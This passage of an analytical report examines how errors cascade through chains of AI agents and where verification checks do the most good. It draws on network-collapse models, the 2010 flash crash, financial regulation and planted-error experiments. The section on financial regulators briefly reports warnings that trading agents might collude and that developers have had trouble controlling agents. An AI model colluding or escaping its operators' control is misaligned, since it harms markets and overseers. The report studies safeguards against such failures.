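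The model pairs every power station with one computer, and if either fails, so does the other. A station or computer also fails if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. If some stations fail at random, a few others are cut off from the main grid and fail too. The computers paired with all these stations then fail and cut off other computers, which shuts down more stations. This continues until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left.

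The table compares a single network with a pair of interdependent networks, using the paper's equations for random networks with an average of four links per node.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |

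A single network keeps some capacity until 75% of its nodes fail. The interdependent pair collapses at 38.6%, and an operator who had seen it survive a 30% loss would have had little reason to expect the collapse. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, also describes how isolated networks decline continuously while interdependent ones collapse abruptly.

A collapse can also seem to have stopped while it is still under way. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes just past the threshold, where the equations predict a long plateau followed by total failure. Some networks failed completely, while others stabilised because of small random differences.

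A few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, help a single network withstand random failures, because such failures seldom hit a hub. Hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. A large AI provider could similarly depend on a small supplier that its customers have never heard of.

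Conditions in the model are harsher than in most real systems, because nobody repairs anything during the collapse and no power station can run without its computer, even briefly. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later showed that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the decline becomes gradual again. A manual fallback or a second supplier could therefore prevent sudden collapse even if only some organisations have one. The model also describes nodes that stop working, whereas a wrong AI output can spread while every system keeps running.

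### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, mostly through automated trading. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the report's timeline and adds its own analysis of the trades.

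At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went through.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The fund's program counted all this trading as volume and sold faster, because its rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more. But much of the trading was the same contracts changing hands. The manufacturer's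 production planner made much the same mistake with the incoming materials.

When the futures became cheaper than the shares they track, other traders bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) describes widespread disruption within minutes and concludes that there was no single culprit.

By 2:45:28, the E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the contract rose 6.4%, to slightly above its price before the fall.

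Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40, briefly sold for one cent.

The crash was not a cascade in the strict sense, because in this account no program received a false fact and each apparently did what its owner had built it to do. It still shows how automated systems can react to one another and produce a result that none of their owners wanted.

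### What caused the crash, and what ended it?

In April 2015, the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one does not intend to fill. The CFTC's head of enforcement said Sarao was "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance" that helped set off the 2010 flash crash, according to HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015). Sarao received a year of home detention after giving the government what it called extraordinary cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

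Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) doubt that Sarao caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, they examined every order for the E-Mini, including those that never led to a trade. They found little or no relationship between orders placed far from the current price, as Sarao's were, and later price movements. They concluded that the data were consistent with the official explanation, a very large sale in a nervous market. However, they couldn't rule out that other programs had treated Sarao's orders as a warning and withdrawn.

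Their support for the official account is stronger evidence than that of Kirilenko and colleagues, whose early results helped shape that account. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-speed traders didn't start the crash but made it worse by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower sellers.

A third paper, *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), puts more weight on the links between markets. Traders who buy wherever a share is cheap normally keep its price similar across exchanges, but these links broke down just before the crash, so a large seller had to rely on the few buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, which seems fair, because the divergence and the crash could have had the same cause.

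The pause may not have ended the crash by itself either. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived with growing delays as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labeling them as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. If traders had withdrawn because the prices they saw made no sense, the labels may have helped bring them back. Aldrich and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and acknowledge that the pause could have made the correction possible.

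### What can a pause do?

In a market, a pause stops the most impatient sellers while buyers decide whether the price is too low. CME used longer pauses, of ten seconds, in December 2018. During these pauses, it accepted orders with a price limit and rejected orders to trade immediately at any price, according to investingLive's *Statement from the Chicago mercantile Exchnage on the ES drop*. Buy orders could therefore build up without being filled immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses like these, followed by a coordinated reopening.

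Coordination between exchanges matters because orders slowed on one can move to another. In 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares, orders moved to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. According to CME Group, the futures had been recovering for more than two minutes when Accenture's share price reached one cent. CME had an interest in showing that its own pause worked better, but the prices support that claim.

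The five-second pause worked under unusually good conditions. Many people outside the market had their own estimates of what the shares were worth and could make money by correcting the price. No bad news justified the fall. CME could stop all trading in the E-Mini because it ran the only exchange for it, and Nasdaq later cancelled trades more than 60% away from the market price.

AI agents that share a wrong file have few of these advantages. Nobody makes money by spotting the error, and if the agents stop for five seconds and reload the same file, they will carry on as before. Giving a person time to investigate might mean stopping all the affected work for hours. There is also usually no equivalent of CME that can stop all the agents at once.

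Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is considering emergency stops for AI trading. Such stops have the best chance of working in trading. Elsewhere, stopping a shared service could itself do serious damage. UK Finance, a banking trade body, notes that the Bank is concerned about precautionary shutdowns as well as attacks on common providers, because either could disrupt many firms at once.

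### Financial authorities and shared models

Regulators have been concerned about shared AI providers for several years. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers, including how essential those suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. The Board also warned that regulators can't easily see the problem. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that dependence on outside suppliers and correlated market behaviour were among the hardest risks to monitor, partly because of missing data.

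In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called on central banks to make sure the next technological surprise doesn't become a test of financial stability. Breeden said that trading agents could make markets more volatile if they all reacted in the same way (Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added in November that such agents might collude or stop providing the buy and sell offers that other traders rely on (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

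The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI was linking financial firms more closely "through common technologies and providers". It also cited recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee believes that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even if every agent worked as intended. As in 2010, there might then be no faulty program to fix.

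These warnings describe what could happen, and the authorities offer little evidence of how likely it is. The Bank is still studying trading agents in simulated markets, and it considers their use in the most important financial functions limited. In an October survey of British financial firms, 80% of those who answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still made. Business Quarter reports that 46% let agents act within set limits, 22% allowed "conditional autonomy" and 2% allowed broad autonomy. Shared models are already common, but most firms have kept some room to intervene between a model's output and an action.

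The Financial Stability Board has also proposed 12 practices for using AI responsibly in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The practices cover suppliers and the management of AI systems throughout their use, and TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) describes them as a call for stronger controls on agents. But the Board's decisions are not legally binding, as the proposal notes.

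### Errors that cross company boundaries

A manufacturer that finds the misread forecast can stop its own four agents. If the forecast has already reached a steel supplier whose agents have bought ore and booked ships, the manufacturer can only ask the supplier to stop. The supplier may not believe the correction, or may have passed the order on to companies the manufacturer doesn't know.

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework sorts agents by how far anyone's authority extends. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop the whole system. Under *federated governance*, several organisations share a platform and agree on rules, but each controls only its own agents. In *open environments*, such as the public internet, agents meet with no central authority.

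At each step, more of the useful controls are beyond the deploying company's reach. A company on a shared platform depends on the platform's rules, and one on the open internet depends on public infrastructure, such as a reliable way to identify the other party's agent. Reid and colleagues conclude that some failures arise from interactions "that no single organisation's controls can reach". Their framework is a way to analyse the problem and doesn't measure how often such failures occur. They also identify gaps that neither single companies nor voluntary groups can close.

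Companies have a financial reason to leave such gaps open. Suppose a check costs $50,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious error from 3% to 1%. Such an error would cost the company $1 million and other companies $20 million. The check saves the company an average of $20,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying. But it saves everyone together $420,000 a year, more than eight times its cost. In general, if the check reduces the chance of the error by Δ, costs c, and the error would cost the company h and others H, the company won't buy a worthwhile check whenever

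Δh < c < Δ(h + H)

Liability can close this gap by making the company pay for H. It works less well if the damage exceeds what the company owns. A company with $5 million can't pay for $20 million in damage, so it has less reason to worry about the other $15 million. Contracts can also shift some of the cost back, but undeclared consumers have no contract.

Carelessness in one company can also make checks less worthwhile for another, as Kunreuther and Heal described in their 2003 work on *interdependent security*. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing itself a ruinous loss and a 20% chance of receiving an equally ruinous error from a partner. A perfect internal check is worth 10% of the loss if the partner fixes its problem, but only 8% if it doesn't, because a fifth of the time the partner's error would ruin the company anyway. If the check costs 9% of the loss and both companies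 are in this position, each will buy it only if it expects the other to. Both could end up unprotected even though both would prefer to be safe.

### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that information move down the chain. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had to document what each model can and can't do, keep that documentation up to date, and give it to developers who build the model into their own systems. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The European Commission can fine providers under these rules from August 2026.

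A developer could learn from this kind of documentation that a model sometimes misreads charts, but not that it misread a particular chart. The documentation goes to developers who integrate the model, and a company that only receives a forecast from somebody else's system has no right to it.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The Act originally scheduled most high-risk rules to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.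 Such a delay would also weaken this reporting duty, since it covers only high-risk systems.

The definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. It is unclear whether the definition covers purely financial losses, which most of the cascades in this report would cause. An error that looks trivial to the first company may also become serious only three companies later, and the first company may never hear about it.

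Financial firms have stricter duties. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, a bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying a computer incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it. It must also tell clients whose financial interests are affected. In California, developers of the most advanced models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. That law concerns catastrophic risks and physical injury, so a costly numerical error wouldn't normally count.

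None of these laws creates a general duty to warn every company that used a wrong output. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so anyone it injures can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. But the rules cover only harm to individuals. The steel supplier's contracts and national law would still determine whether it could recover the money it wasted.

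### Has it happened yet?

No documented cascade of AI output had done economy-wide harm by early December 2026. The Cloudflare outage and the failures of November 2026 show that computer faults can disrupt much of an economy, but nobody has traced any of these incidents to a wrong answer from a model.

Sceptics have good reasons to expect most errors to stay small. Many errors in the experiments with agents shrank or died out. People also step in, and companies switch to other suppliers. Even the flash crash mostly reversed within the hour, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little lasting harm to the economy.

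The closest thing to an economy-wide cascade of false content may be a brief market fall in April 2013. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, an incident that INSEAD Knowledge lists among the causes of flash crashes. Share prices dropped sharply, then recovered within minutes once other sources denied the report. In this case, the false claim was easy to check and thousands of people had a reason to check it.

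The British Post Office scandal is a less comforting precedent. Faulty accounting software called Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts that didn't exist, and the Post Office, prosecutors and courts treated its figures as reliable. More than 900 people who ran branches were convicted, and it took about two decades to begin clearing their names on a large scale. Horizon was not AI, and the harm fell on one group of people. But the error spread silently from one institution to the next, even with people at every handoff. It did this harm without spreading quickly because the people who knew the figures were wrong couldn't get anyone to believe them.

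The lack of an AI disaster so far is also weak evidence about the future. Suppose agents have been in wide use for two years, and disasters happen at random at an average rate of 1.5 a year. There would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, so two years without a disaster can't rule out even a rate that high. A much lower rate is more plausible, but two years without a disaster is little help in estimating how much lower, especially since so few financial firms have given their agents broad autonomy yet.

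## Where in a chain does a check prevent the most harm?

A *check* is any test at a handoff that can block, correct or flag an output before a consumer uses it. Its average value per output is

V = pdH − c − (1 − p)fF

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the share of errors the check catches, and H is the harm that catching an error can still prevent. The cost of running the check is c, the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags is f, and the cost of each false alarm is F.

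The best place for a check is hard to choose because three things change along the chain. The chance that there is an error to catch (p) tends to rise, because later checks can catch errors from more steps. But the chance that the check detects an error (d) often falls as agents turn figures into prose, and the harm it can still prevent (H) falls as agents act on those figures.

Suppose one in 1,000 outputs from a data service is wrong, and each output goes to 1,000 consumers, who each lose $100 if they use a wrong one. The expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 × $100, or $100 per output. A single check that catches 75% of errors before the output is distributed saves $75 per output. Checks at every consumer that catch 50% save $50 and must run 1,000 times, so they are worthwhile only if each costs less than five cents. Even if the consumers' checks also caught 75%, they would save the same $75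 but require 1,000 times as many checks.

Fan-out also multiplies the cost of false alarms. If each consumer loses $1 when the service holds back a correct output, a central check that flags 1% of correct outputs costs about $10 per output in false alarms. If it flags 7.5%, the false alarms cost as much as the check saves.

Consumers' checks can prevent more harm if consumers warn one another. With 1,000 independent checks that each catch half of all errors, at least one would almost certainly catch any given error. A warning helps only if it arrives before the other consumers act, which is why a staged release pauses between groups. If every consumer runs the same checking model, they may also all miss the same error.

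The cost c includes the benefit of using the same resources elsewhere. In the model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a checking model and a retry use tokens that the agent could have used to get the answer right the first time. A check can therefore catch many errors and still leave the system worse off.

Factories have long used a simpler version of this rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the all-or-none rule from W. Edwards Deming's *Out of the Crisis*. If a share p of incoming parts is defective, inspecting a part costs k₁, and repairing a product with a bad part costs k₂, then inspection saves money when pk₂ > k₁. The same comparison applies to every part, so inspecting only a sample is never cheapest. This assumes that every part is equally likely to be defective. The chance of error varies more among AI outputs, so it may be worth checking every figure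 that an agent reads from a chart but none that it copies from a table.

### Four agents and 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested how the position of a check affects what it catches. They built a chain of four agents to answer questions about companies' financial filings. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer could not compare the report with the filings.

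After the researcher finished, a program planted 346 errors in the answers to 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's example of the danger, an agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes it to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis.

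In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked each agent's output for suspicious claims without access to any source. Separately, a simple program compared the numbers with reference answers, evidence from the filings and the researcher's original figures.

| Output checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the number matcher | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
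| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline in detection came before the reviewer, as the analyst and writer transformed the figures. Singh and Pawar conclude that the chain itself makes errors invisible. But the percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, and later agents probably dropped some of the wrong figures. In the third experiment, which used a different model for the agents, nearly 40% of the errors disappeared without any checks. A check can't find a figure that is no longer there, so part of the decline may be harmless.

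The second experiment gave other models the same task at the first stage, where errors should be easiest to find. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All these models caught a larger share of the wrong percentages than of the wrong dollar amounts. Without the filing, a model can only judge whether a number is plausible, and $71.2 billion is a plausible cost for Boeing. Newer models may do better at this.

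The third experiment compared three versions of the chain, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks. Another ran the number matcher once, after the reviewer. The third ran it at each of the three handoffs and passed a note with any correction to the next agent.

| | No checks | Final check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
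| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at each handoff used no language model and added about 0.9 seconds in total. They lowered the quality score, apparently because agents often removed a wrong figure without supplying the correct one. This happened in 87 of the 266 cases in which a check caught a planted error. The scoring also favoured fluent falsehoods because it measured only whether a report was internally consistent.

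### Were the early checks better because they were early?

Singh and Pawar say their design isolates the effect of timing, but the early checks also passed corrections to an agent that could use them. The final check ran after the last agent had finished and could not send the report back, so it could hardly have changed how many errors survived. In the first experiment, the number matcher caught 67.1% of errors in the reviewer's output. A final check that caught as many might have prevented much of the harm if it had been able to block a report or order a revision.

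All the checks also had reference answers, which a company would seldom have for a new question. Checking the researcher's figures against the original filing is more realistic, but that check could misread the filing too. The 16.2% result therefore shows what nearly ideal checks can achieve.

The two later checks caught only about five of the 85 errors that the first check missed. A check's *escape rate* is the share of errors that pass it undetected, and the three rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. If the checks had been independent, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%, of errors would have escaped all three, so together the checks would have caught about 89%. They actually caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% that the first check caught alone. All three used the same matching program, so a number in a format it couldn't match would probably get past all three checks.

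There is similar evidence that stacking different checks can add little. *RouteAudit* (2026) tested combinations of verifiers on answers to school mathematics problems. In three of four settings, a single verifier matched the full set.

An agent may leave an error in its text even after a check has caught it. After the first check, 70.2% of the planted errors were still in the analyst's text, though the analyst may have quoted some only to reject them. After the second, 24.6% were still in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% in the chain without checks. The second check may have helped mainly by repeating warnings that the analyst had ignored. Singh and Pawar say the first check is worth more than the other two combined, but they didn't test a chain with only the first check.

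The third check's escape rate of 89.3% is also misleading, because it counts all 346 errors, most of which were gone by then. The third check caught 10.7% of the original errors when only 24.6% were still in the text, or about 43% of those that remained. On the same basis, the first two checks caught about 78% and 74%. Errors do seem harder to catch once they are part of a narrative, but the paper's conclusion that they are nearly impossible to catch is much too strong.

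It is also unclear how often the checks flagged correct figures. Singh and Pawar report one false alarm in 266 interventions, or 0.4%. That is the share of alarms that were false, but f in the formula is the share of correct outputs that a check flags. The two can be far apart when errors are rare. If a check catches 75% of errors and flags 1% of correct figures, and one figure in 1,000 is wrong, about 93% of its alarms will be false. The checks also caught exactly 266 planted errors, so the sample may have left out most flags on other figures.

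### What if the error enters later?

Every planted error in this experiment entered at the first step, which is the best case for an early check. A check after the researcher cannot catch a mistake the analyst makes later.

Suppose a chain has four steps, and a check catches 80% of the errors made in the step just before it. The catch rate falls by 20 percentage points for each further step between the error and the check. The table shows the share of all errors that one check would catch.

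| Position of the check | If all errors enter at step 1 | If errors are equally likely at every step |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 80% | 20% |
| After step 2 | 60% | 35% |
| After step 3 | 40% | 45% |
| After step 4 | 20% | 50% |

The best position moves from the beginning to the end, even though the check gets no better at finding old errors. This result assumes that a catch at the end prevents as much harm as an earlier one, which is true only if no agent has acted on the error in the meantime. Real chains probably fall between the two columns. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the fault that led to the failure tended to come early, but their method favoured early faults.

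*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) planted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows by changing agents' instructions, removing context or replacing outputs with wrong ones, then measured the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often repaired faults in the middle. The method partly explains the result for the last step, because about 53% of the faults were replaced outputs, and replacing the last step's output with a wrong one makes the final answer wrong almost by definition.

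When the number of checks is limited, their rule is to check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps that combine the most inputs. This gave more accurate answers than placing the same number of checks randomly or at even intervals. Singh and Pawar also recommend a check wherever parallel outputs merge, and another before an agent writes to long-term memory, since every agent that later reads the memory receives the error.

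Ro and colleagues found little or no link between a step's fan-out and the damage from a fault there. This finding may not apply to the example of the data service with 1,000 consumers, because they measured only one final answer per workflow. A fault that spread through several branches could therefore do no more harm than one wrong answer. When consumers act separately and each loses money, the losses add up. The experiments with star-shaped frameworks also showed that an error at a hub can spread much further than one at a worker.

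### The case for a final check

The best-known argument for late checks comes from computer networking. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disks, the copying software, the memory or the network could corrupt the file, or either computer could crash. A network that checks every message protects against only some of these faults.

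A program that copies a file from one computer to another can protect against corruption anywhere on the route with one test at the end. It stores a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the original. After writing the copy to the second computer's disk, it reads the copy back and calculates the checksum again. If the two numbers differ, it copies the file again. Because the test covers the entire route, the designer doesn't have to predict where a fault will occur.

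The paper describes a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where checks at every step gave programmers false confidence. The network tested each packet of data as it travelled between gateways, the computers that linked local networks, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printed listings.

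Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for early checks, which can save a lot of repeated work. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and the program needs an average of 2.7 attempts. A file of 1,000 messages would need about 23,000 attempts. Checking and resending individual messages solves this problem. These checks needn't be perfect, because the final check catches errors they miss.

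An end-to-end check works well for files because a checksum can show almost certainly whether a copy matches the original, retrying takes little effort, and nobody uses the copy until it has passed. A report written by an AI agent isn't supposed to match its source word for word, so a final check needs both the source and a way to compare the two. In the financial chain, the reviewer didn't have the source, and the final check couldn't order another attempt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a proper end-to-end check.

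Saltzer and colleagues also warn that their argument is a guideline and that designers must identify the right end points. In a phone call, a short burst of noise does less harm than a delay, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. A recorded message needs more accuracy, because the listener can't ask for a repeat. In a chain of agents, every action outside the system is its own end point. A check on the manufacturer's finished production plan comes too late to stop the steel order that the procurement agent has already placed.

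### Helping one agent instead of all of them

If one agent in a chain is especially vulnerable, helping that agent may take fewer resources than adding checks everywhere. Yu and colleagues tested this with REPA, their method for estimating how an error passes from agent to agent. They used it to choose one agent in each workflow and gave that agent relevant passages retrieved from documents. On average, accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than in the same workflows without retrieval, and token use was 16% higher.

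Giving the passages to the chosen agent led to higher accuracy than giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow, and used fewer tokens, on all three Qwen models. It used only 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving them to every agent. Compared with giving them to every agent, accuracy was four points higher on the largest model, two points lower on another, and more than two points lower on the third.

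These results support targeted help more than REPA's choice of target, because the retrieval test never tried helping a single agent chosen at random. Retrieval also isn't strictly a check. The researchers hadn't planted any errors in this test, and the retrieved passages may have given the agent facts it didn't know.

A separate test compared ways of choosing which agent to repair. The researchers disabled one or two agents in each workflow, used each method to choose one agent, and restored that agent's original instructions. Accuracy was about 17% with the agents disabled and 32% when all of them worked. Restoring the agent that REPA chose raised it to 31%, more than restoring a random agent, the last agent, or the agent whose output had changed most. However, REPA needed a run of the same question with no agents disabled for comparison, and the disabled agents produced obvious placeholders,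 which would be easier to trace than a plausible wrong number.

When agents revise their views in a loop, a delayed check can also introduce an error. Suppose an estimate is 10 units too high and a checker tells the agents to lower it by 10. If the checker then reads a message sent before the correction and repeats the instruction, the estimate ends up 10 units too low. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that strong corrections based on old information can make the agents' views unstable. In an exploratory test with an artificial correction signal, five of six language models varied more with a longer delay. The paper's tests on factual questions were inconclusive, so it isn't clear how much this matters in practice.

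### How factories place inspections

Factories face much the same choice when a product passes through a series of machines. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) describes the two extremes. Inspecting after every stage finds defects early, but the inspections may cost more than they save. Inspecting only at the end is cheaper, but a defect from the first stage may mean repeating all the work.

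Suppose a product goes through three steps that cost $10 each, and each step has a 10% chance of spoiling it. An inspection catches every fault and sends a spoiled product back to the point just after the previous inspection. The table shows the average cost of a good product.

| Cost of one inspection | Only at the end | After steps 2 and 3 | After every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $42.52 | $38.15 | $36.67 |
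| $5 | $48.01 | $47.53 | $50.00 |
| $10 | $54.87 | $59.26 | $66.67 |

Each layout is best at one of the three prices. The best layout also depends on how reliable each step is. If each step has only a 1% chance of spoiling the product, a single inspection at the end is cheapest even when inspections cost $1. Similarly, more reliable agents may need fewer intermediate checks if a final check catches the remaining errors before they do harm.

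The number of possible layouts of checks doubles with every step added to a chain. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, note that a line with 21 workstations has more than two million. Their program could compare every layout on short lines, but they estimated that it would need 180 hours for a line with 20 workstations.

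Raviv's *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit* (2012) avoids most of this work by calculating the cost of each possible stretch between two inspections. If an inspection catches every fault since the last one, the cost of a stretch doesn't depend on where the other inspections are. Finding the cheapest layout is then like finding the shortest route on a map, with the stretches as roads and their costs as distances. For 21 workstations, this means comparing a few hundred stretches instead of two million layouts.

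The shortcut is less reliable for AI because errors get past the checks, which makes the value of each check depend on what the earlier ones missed. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues call perfect inspection an unrealistic assumption, though many of the factory models they reviewed make it. With imperfect inspection, even deciding whether to inspect at a single stage can be complicated. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* shows that the best policy is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but that this pattern doesn't always hold.

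Factory models may also understate the value of a check placed before a chain splits. A defective part normally ends up in one product, but software can easily copy a wrong figure to thousands of recipients.

Some inspections have to happen before the next step makes them impractical. Raviv gives the example of a circuit board, which is hard to inspect once it is inside a laptop. The planner can exclude every layout that leaves the board's inspection until after it is installed.

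The manufacturer's forecast needs a check at a similar point, before the agent that can see the sales chart passes the number on. The procurement agent couldn't tell from past orders whether 105,000 units came from a misread label or a real surge in demand. A second check, just before the procurement agent places an order, would catch later mistakes, such as a wrong quantity of steel, but it would need the chart to catch the misread label.

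Ro and colleagues show that later steps in a chain don't always have to wait for a check. Their system starts those steps while the check is running, then discards and repeats their work if the check changes the result. On one coding benchmark, this cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 48.7%. The same approach could let the manufacturer's agents draft a production plan before anyone has confirmed the forecast, as long as they don't buy steel or book trucks until the check is complete.

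## What kinds of check work, and what do they cost?

The cheapest check is a fixed rule in ordinary code, such as a limit on the size of a file. It takes almost no time and would have stopped Cloudflare's oversized feature file. But a rule that accepts any forecast below 200,000 units lets 105,000 through. Catching a plausible mistake usually takes a second look at the work, and the ways of getting one differ a lot:

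| Check | Good at catching | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work and voting | Random slips | Mistakes that every copy makes | A full extra attempt per vote |
| Comparing claims with confirmed ones | Contradictions | New claims with no evidence either way | Computation and delay on every message |
| Asking the sender to clarify | Missing details | Wrong figures that look complete | A short delay at some handoffs |
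| Making one agent responsible for the whole | Faults that no single part reveals | Faults that agent can't see | One agent's time |
| Human approval | Rare, serious actions | Bad requests among hundreds of routine ones | Attention |
| Source records | Errors found after release | Errors nobody reports | Record-keeping at every handoff |

### Repeating the work and voting

If three independent checkers each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of the time. If the three are identical and always give the same answer, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third checkers add cost without reducing errors.

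John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, used this effect to show that a reliable machine can consist of unreliable parts. In these lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, three copies of a circuit receive the same input and a vote counter passes on the majority's answer. The vote counter can fail too. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the vote counter fails with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is

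ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With a perfect vote counter and an η of 10%, this gives the 2.8% above. Voting again after every stage stops errors from building up, provided ε is below one sixth. With an ε of 8%, the error rate settles at about 10%, however many stages there are. If ε is one sixth or more, the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. (The full proof for general circuits needed a much lower ε, below 0.73%.)

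A machine that corrects errors by voting can't be more reliable than its last vote counter. Von Neumann removed that limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of parallel lines, but this required a lot of extra hardware. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing once in 200 operations, would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors.

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers, because ordinary code can compare them exactly. When the answers are paragraphs, another model usually has to decide whether two of them agree, so the vote counter can also make mistakes. Von Neumann's calculation also assumes that parts fail independently, although he acknowledged that dependent failures were more realistic.

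### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

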